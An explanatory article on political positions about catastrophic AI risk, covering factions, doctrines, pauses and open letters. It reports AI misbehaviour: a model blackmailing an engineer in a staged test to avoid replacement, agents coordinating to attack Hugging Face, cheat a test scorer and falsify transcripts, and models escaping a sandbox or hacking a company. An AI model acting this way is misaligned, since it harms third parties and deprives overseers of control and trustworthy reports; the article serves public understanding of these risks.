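# Political positions on catastrophic AI risk and how they relate to ideology and geopolitics

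## What is catastrophic AI risk, and what are the main political positions on it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of a large part of humanity or comparable, irreversible harm. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces much of the worry to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself. The risk became a political issue after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for slower development and President Trump was refusing. Populists on the left and the right, who agree on little else, wanted to rein in the industry, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

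Writers use different thresholds for "catastrophic". In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a catastrophe as an event, or a set of related events, that kills at least 100 million people or causes morally comparable harm. That death toll is a little over one per cent of the people now alive, far short of extinction. Comparable harm includes outcomes in which most people survive but humanity permanently loses the power to decide its own future.

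Other statements set a higher bar, human extinction. A person can find extinction far-fetched and still accept a serious risk of 100 million deaths. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed.

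Most of the scenarios concern systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so forecasts of when AGI will arrive often refer to different things. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while Amadori and colleagues require only that it can automate most of the tasks people perform. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means that an AI system acts as its designers or users intend, so an aligned system can still do great harm if its users intend harm.

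### The forms a catastrophe could take

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, and only one of them, loss of control, depends on a failure of alignment. In this scenario, AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. The reasoning is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would tend to acquire them and resist interference.

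Amadori and colleagues cite a small example of this pattern from a test by the AI company Anthropic. Testers gave the model Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that an engineer who was having an affair was about to replace it with a new system. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. The testers had staged the scenario, and the model lacked the abilities it would need to actually escape. In 2026, however, OpenAI's systems did breach a real company, the AI start-up Hugging Face.

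Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that people could use it to create biological weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a larger danger, in which a group or an individual gets control of AGI and uses it to dominate the world. Better alignment doesn't protect against this, because the system does what its controllers want. They also allow that the risks of misuse and misalignment may trade off against each other, so that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI would make catastrophic misuse more likely.

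War between states over AI could begin before anyone has built AGI. A government has a motive to strike first if it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. It might, for instance, fire missiles at the data centre that houses the rival's system. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate, because AI-based intelligence might locate the submarines and warheads needed for retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even the impression of such a capability could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert.

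Power could also pass to AI systems gradually, even if every system works as intended. For example, an army's generals might defer to AI because the opposing army's generals already do and human decisions have become too slow. Companies and ministries face the same pressure from their own competitors. No single step looks reckless, but people may end up unable to regain control of the decisions. Accumulative risk, the remaining item on the list, also requires no malicious actor. A series of AI-driven disruptions weakens institutions until they collapse in a cascade.

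The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If that is right, five independent dangers with a 2 per cent chance each (an invented figure) would together carry an almost 10 per cent chance that at least one came true. But all five hypotheses assume substantial further gains in AI capability, as the two concede in a footnote. They take this for granted because their opponents, who want to race to AGI, believe it too. Someone who expects progress to stall can therefore reject all five.

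### Who believes what

At least six positions on these dangers are active in American politics.

| Position | What is the danger? | What should governments do? | Who holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Loss of control or misuse could kill much of humanity | Bind frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) by law; some want a halt | Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei |
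| Accelerationists | Stagnation and regulation do more harm than AI | Let companies build; replace state AI laws with one federal law | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Garry Tan |
| China-focused strategists | China gains a decisive strategic advantage | Speed up American AI and slow down China's | Leopold Aschenbrenner, US-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Sceptics of the risk | Takeover by AI is speculative or very distant | Put known threats first | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng |
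| AI ethics critics | AI already does harm through bias, surveillance and exploited labour | Regulate present uses; refuse harmful systems | Timnit Gebru, Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) |
| Populists of left and right | A few companies gain power while workers and children pay | Restrict data centres, protect minors, curb the industry's power | Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon |

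People in the same row can still disagree. Among safety advocates, Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, wants to shut down frontier development, while Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, asks for rules. In *The AI Factions*, Gage describes Anthropic as the camp's flashpoint, because some safety advocates see the company as a hypocrite and others see it as the best hope.

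Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one founding text from each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, describes an AI that would disempower and destroy humanity, so that everyone loses. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees stagnation as the enemy because he believes that "everything good is downstream of growth". DAIR focuses on marginalised communities and treats refusing a harmful system as a legitimate choice, even if the system is technically feasible. One text per group can show how the ideas in each position fit together, but it provides little evidence of how many people hold the position in that form.

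The China-focused strategists fear that AI will work as intended but be in the wrong hands. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that many who argue this way also accept that AGI might escape human control, which separates them from the sceptics. The sceptics' case is partly about priorities. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. In the most common chain on the sceptical side, speakers rank climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict above any takeover by AI. Engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict are themselves close to forms of catastrophic AI risk, at least where AI helps to design the pathogen or start the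 war, so someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may still accept other catastrophic risks from it.

Populists often call for the same restrictions on AI as safety advocates, but for different reasons. Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, wants AI "stopped, slowed down and put in the control of humans" and complains that big technology companies will reduce Americans to "digital serfs", according to Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*. Senator Josh Hawley objects to what he calls transhumanism, the use of AI to enhance human bodies and minds. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds this wing's policy proposals sometimes vague, especially on jobs, but more specific on children's access to chatbots and on data centres. On the left, Gage describes a faction that starts from the question "who has power?" and uses near-term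 harms such as surveillance and job loss to organise people around demands about wealth and control. Its main tactic is to push for a moratorium on data centres, though some in the faction think this is the wrong fight.

### Three maps that do not match

The six rows are one way to group the positions. Amadori and colleagues instead group them by what people predict, which gives three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out or live on without power. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many human tasks but leave states and the economy recognisably in place. The dominance and extinction doctrines share many beliefs, including that AI will progress quickly and that nobody could restrain a superintelligence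 with hostile goals. They disagree about whether engineers will solve alignment in time.

In *The AI factions*, a later edition of the same guide, Gage (2026) sorts by coalition and money. Her six factions are the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, written by the news agency AFP in September 2026, is the simplest of the three, with doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle.

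Amodei is a good test of the three classification schemes. AFP calls him a doomer, and Gage says his company funds the AI Safety faction. Amadori and colleagues cite him under all three of their doctrines: dominance because he wants democracies to turn an AI lead into a lasting advantage, extinction because he assigns a substantial probability to catastrophe, and replacement because his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a prosperous world in which states and economies carry on. They admit that many experts hedge across doctrines. This makes their scheme weak at predicting how someone will vote or lobby.

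Sources also differ on where OpenAI belongs. The Standard places it in the cautious middle, whereas Gage lists its president, Greg Brockman, among the main funders of the Tech Right's campaign network.

The classifications also treat China differently. Amadori and colleagues make the pursuit of dominance a doctrine of its own. Gage includes the rivalry only through the Tech Right's belief that regulation helps China, and AFP has no separate camp for it. Sceptics are also hard to place. AFP lists Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers existential danger overblown, in the go-faster camp. The replacement doctrine groups him with Andreessen, but also with Gary Marcus, who doubts that AGI is near yet warns that AI threatens democracy. Grouping people by forecast can therefore put together those who want opposite laws.

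Gage's guide has a clear advantage in covering populists, whom a classification by predictions misses because most of them make no particular prediction about superintelligence. It also explains why the camps misunderstand each other. In the earlier edition, Gage notes that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction, bias and discrimination to another, and child safety to a third, while the Tech Right takes it as an attempt by big companies to capture their regulators.

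*AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses automated sorting and arrives at a different set of groups. The researcher collected about 400,000 tweets from some 740 accounts, had an AI model summarise each account's views, and grouped the summaries into five clusters. Safety advocates split into a pragmatic establishment and a group with high estimates of the probability of doom, while supporters of open-source AI formed their own cluster. None of the five is populist, probably because the sample reflects people who write about AI at length on Twitter more than it reflects voters.

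### The two questions underneath

Most of the positions come down to two answers: how likely a catastrophe is, and what slowing down would cost.

Estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe span almost the whole possible range. Amadori and colleagues list personal estimates from 0 per cent for LeCun, through 50 per cent for Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, to more than 95 per cent for Yudkowsky. These numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. The list gives Hinton 50 per cent, but the source is an interview in which he said he was "kind of 50-50" on whether people would find a good way forward. Elsewhere the same paper quotes him as giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within three decades. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent includes misuse and conflict between nations as well as failures of the AI itself. The estimates reflect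 attitudes towards differently defined events, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

People see different downsides to slowing AI development. Accelerationists argue that it would delay or prevent new medicines and economic growth, while strategists worry that China might gain a lead. Slowing down could also delay safety research if researchers can only learn to align powerful systems by working on them. Populists think most people would lose little, since they expect most of the gains from AI to go to a small elite. The case for slowing down also depends on how much it would lower the risk. Someone who thinks a rival will build the same system a few months later will expect little benefit from a pause, even if they think catastrophe is likely.

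Elon Musk and Amodei give similar odds but have drawn different conclusions from them. Musk has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Amodei argued in a 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that democracies can prevail only if their companies have better models than China's. On that view, a pause that China did not join would itself be dangerous.

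Both Musk and Amodei changed their positions. Musk founded a frontier developer, xAI, and spent heavily to elect Trump, who later rejected calls to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Musk replied that "Dario is right", The New York Times reported.

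## Why do advocates say preventing catastrophe should come first?

Safety advocates can argue for putting prevention first without showing that a catastrophe is likely. They argue that some of the harm would be permanent, that safety research and laws take longer to develop than new AI capabilities, and that the companies setting the pace would pay for only a fraction of the damage. Some people who accept all of this want to halt frontier development, while others want the most careful companies to stay ahead.

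### Failures that nobody can correct

Engineers make most technologies safe by learning from failure. After a plane crash, investigators find the faulty part and the manufacturer changes the design. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, nobody could change its design afterward.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers can test an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower them, but their safety methods must work the first time it is strong enough to do so. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch. They add that developers grow a modern AI system rather than design it piece by piece, adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well. Nobody can read those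 numbers well enough to predict what the system will do in a new situation.

Dario Amodei is more hopeful about learning from weaker systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, developers will see many small failures before they risk a fatal one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a weak system's good behaviour poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave, because the weak system cannot yet take over. Nobody can test which view is right until much stronger systems exist.

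The argument from irreversibility is stronger for some dangers than for others. An engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people would leave survivors who could pass laws and improve safeguards. The claim that humanity gets only one attempt therefore applies mainly to loss of control, and perhaps to a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent.

### Why time matters

AI capabilities may soon improve faster than they do now, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen. AI systems already do much of the coding in AI engineering. Better systems could speed up research on algorithms and chips, which would produce even better systems. Amodei believes that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, has driven progress since about the summer of 2026. If progress speeds up, new models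 would arrive sooner, but people might still need as long to understand each one.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic redacted many details, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. The finding is decent evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker evidence that developers are about to lose control of AI progress.

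Amodei now believes that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for testing, more reliable operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He does not show how he arrived at a year or two, and a slowdown would achieve little if companies used the time for something else.

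Legislatures move more slowly than AI labs. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay on the gap between the speed of AI and that of policymaking. By September he was arguing that companies should agree on standards among themselves while lawmakers worked on legislation.

### Who profits and who pays

Suppose that releasing a model six months early would earn its developer $5 billion and add a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. (These figures are invented.) The expected damage is $10 billion, so the world would do better to wait. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it has a strong financial reason to release early.

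Courts can reduce this problem by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but no court can collect more than a company has. Amodei wants to keep these liability rules and add regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability alone is not enough.

Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that spends another three months testing a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that does not. Every company might prefer that they all test for longer, yet each does better by hurrying, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI industry. The worry dates back to at least 2017, when leading researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that developers "should actively cooperate to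 avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* recounts.

Anthropic's rules have changed under this pressure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable defence of the change is that if one company pauses and its rivals do not, the world may get much the same systems a little later, from less careful people. But this is the problem advocates describe, since even a company unusually concerned about catastrophe decided that it could not promise to stop alone.

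The sums at stake are large and growing. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company's promises.

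Companies have commercial reasons to invest in some kinds of safety. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's safety work had helped it win large corporate customers, because many of the same measures made its models more reliable and easier to control. This makes the incentive problem narrower than advocates sometimes suggest. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

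Some advocates also doubt that cooperation is as hard as the industry claims. In April, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, named four people who say that AI poses a huge risk: Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. She asked why they could not simply talk to each other and agree to hold back. The other three later expressed support for Amodei's call in September, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But goodwill among the four executives does not solve two problems. On 30 November OpenAI was still complaining that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported. Amodei also says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

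### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and intended each to work in isolation. Instead, hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then invited in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of an unnoticed error in the test. These agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000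 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and they falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators evaluated. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

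Amodei concludes that a swarm with similar goals and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

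The attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate against their instructions without a person telling them to. It does not show that their goal was power over people. Everything the investigators described them doing served the narrow aim of passing a test, which itself consisted of breaking into software. This is only limited reassurance, because the theory behind loss of control predicts that a system with an ordinary goal will seek access and resources if they help. But Amodei's extrapolation from this attack to control of the internet is a judgement about future capabilities, which the investigators did not measure.

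The investigation also had limits. Wijk and two colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read much of the material. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies, and they did not establish why the agents under investigation behaved as they did. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged independent investigations into causes, to determine whether particular training runs had taught a model the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

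Some people see the attack as ordinary negligence by a company that had set up a test badly. Alberto thinks Amodei's argument does not depend on whether they are right. He has a point, because if a leading developer can make such mistakes with today's systems, advocates have reason to worry about its future systems.

### What the open letters ask for

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI proposed no specific policy, which helps explain why the heads of competing AI companies and their critics could all sign it.

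The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, was far more demanding. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people signed it in its early days, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* lists Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle and an adviser to the Pope on AI among the supporters. Support has spread well beyond AI researchers, though many of the signatories have no special knowledge of the technology.

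The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 have that knowledge. They worked at frontier AI companies and numbered 1,324 by Willison's count, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their argument that no company or country could slow progress alone.

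The letter's request was modest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the signatories wanted to prepare for a future slowdown and did not ask for one now. He found their fear more revealing than their proposal because it showed that many people inside the labs expected AI research to accelerate soon. Signing was fairly safe for employees whose bosses had signed.

In September Amodei went further and proposed a three-step plan to slow down. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, and said training would continue.

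- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give an outside team ongoing access, much like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
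- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Evaluators come first because nobody can enforce a promise to slow down without a way to check it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus* (2026) reported that the company can't veto what the researchers publish but can require redactions in certain narrow categories, and that the researchers may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says the labs have not delivered full employee-like access, partly because they want to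 protect their intellectual property.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turned the plan into an outline for US legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators in. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development in general. According to UA.News, Amodei wants developers to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. That would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test and so would have fallen outside a law that applied only to commercial products.

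### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting shortly before 11 September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

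Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches. In November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, to January. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic says it used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

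Some delays were involuntary. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reported, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 because of US officials' concerns.

The voluntary pauses are evidence against the claim that slowing down alone is too damaging for any lab. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning of its November announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. But the pauses were short, and the labs kept releasing new products. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay.

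Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a company has really slowed down. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company itself decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work. The blogger still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

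### Should developers halt, or should the careful ones lead?

Advocates of a halt argue that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence if nobody knows how to control it, because a careful company would cause the same disaster as a careless one. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, says that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. Rules on deployment are not enough, he argues, because a sufficiently capable system could escape or help its owners seize power before it went on sale.

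Halt advocates also consider the existing pauses far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is nearby. He says Amodei's proposal is like slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day pauses would then add only 84 days.

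Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He argues that a company at the frontier can develop better safeguards, publish them and show rivals that caution is compatible with commercial success, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and he gives no figures. A better-documented case is his promise to admit embedded evaluators, which Altman quickly matched. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states.

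Amodei acknowledges that although a company can influence its rivals more easily if it leads, its lead also drives them to move faster. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which he thinks are still woefully inadequate. Amodei also concedes that his strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. His argument therefore supports having a careful company near the frontier more strongly than having one in the lead.

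Much of this dispute is about whether further work on frontier models will solve alignment. If it will, a careful developer gains vital knowledge by staying near the front, but otherwise the work mainly brings the danger closer. People also disagree about whether a halt could include everyone. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that all relevant parties joined. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but Amodei would still have other reasons to build AI, because he expects great benefits from it and believes that people can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it, or of how he would discover that he was wrong.

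### Is this an argument for stopping everything?

People can imagine almost any new technology causing a disaster. If advocates can demand a halt without saying how likely the disaster is, the same reasoning seems to rule out gene therapy or a new particle accelerator.

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. They didn't need an exact probability, because they had a strong reason to think it was tiny. Nobody has a comparable reason to think the risk from superintelligence is tiny, and some of the people building AI give far higher estimates, such as Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent.

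Advocates can therefore limit their principle to technologies that could plausibly cause permanent, worldwide harm, when nobody can show that the chance is very small. A failed gene therapy might kill patients, but doctors could stop using it, so the principle would not forbid the research. It would not forbid most AI products either, since a product such as a translation tool has no plausible route to a takeover.

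This answers the charge that precaution would stop everything, but only for someone who accepts that a plausible route exists. Häggström's driver should stop because he knows he is close to a canyon, whereas a sceptic who believes today's methods will never lead to superintelligence thinks there is no canyon nearby.

The principle also needs a rule for when development can resume. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban after a broad scientific consensus, but experts' estimates of the danger are still far apart. If they never converge, the ban would become permanent. Advocates could avoid this by naming a test that a developer must pass. In its November essay, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, starting with whether people can still monitor the model. The thresholds would be based partly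 on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Governments could check this without first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, though they would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough.

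## Why do accelerationists say the risk should not slow development?

Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible because they think restraint would do more harm than the technology. They rarely respond directly to the argument about irreversible failure. Most either deny that an AI system could want anything or fear AI less than the governments and companies that would restrain it, and a few would not mind if AI replaced humanity.

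### From a Twitter account to Meta

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. In a conversation with Marc Andreessen, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists and other "hall monitors" who, as he saw it, wanted to control everyone else's lives. Two months after the announcement, Verdon and a co-author who goes by bayeslord published their principles as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

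Andreessen (2023) wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* for a wider audience. He considered five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepted only the last. He published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, and in January 2026 his firm reissued a podcast episode about it by Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

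Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is a more cautious ally of the accelerationists. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he argues for giving superintelligence to everyone and against slowing American companies down. But unlike Andreessen, he takes loss of control seriously. He had a new reason to do so, because a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

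### What physics favours

Verdon and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb the energy well and give it off as heat. They argue that life is one such arrangement, and that it spreads because more copies use more energy. Intelligence helps living things find that energy. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that do the same, and capitalism, which moves resources to whichever of them is most useful, as itself a form of intelligence. In their view, AI continues this series, so anyone who speeds it up is following the "will of the universe".

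Accelerationists draw more from this physics than it proves. They rely on an established result by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Roughly, a process that produces an amount of entropy σ (in suitable units) is e^σ times as likely as the same process running backwards. For σ = 10, that is about 22,000 times as likely, and for everyday objects σ is so large that broken eggs never reassemble. But the formula only compares a process with its own reversal, so it doesn't show whether companies are more likely to build superintelligence in 2028 or wait until 2040. Both futures turn plenty of energy into heat, and neither is the other run backwards. To conclude from the formula that the universe favors intelligence, accelerationists need further assumptions about which changes happen fastest.

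Even if physics did favour more intelligence, that would only predict what will happen, and people would still have to decide whether they wanted it. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about how the world is can't establish how anyone ought to act without a premise about what is good. One reader made a similar point under the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nitrogen and phosphorus back in the soil. The doctor may be right about the soil, but that wouldn't justify refusing treatment. Likewise, a wildfire releases a forest's energy far faster than the living trees do, but that is no reason to start one.

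Some supporters answer that fighting the universe is pointless. But if acceleration is bound to happen, no movement is needed to promote it. People who can slow it down still need a reason not to. Verdon's reason is that he thinks a universe with more intelligence and consciousness is better. That is a moral view others can accept or reject, and the thermodynamic argument gives them no further reason to accept it.

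The *Notes* also argue, more convincingly, that nobody at the top of a large society sees enough of it to steer it well. Regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system, and if the people at the top are corrupt, everyone below them suffers. The two think it is better to let many companies try many things and see what spreads. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. A regulator who suppresses variety therefore also slows adaptation. Andreessen's manifesto likewise describes markets as "an exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system", a line that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote.

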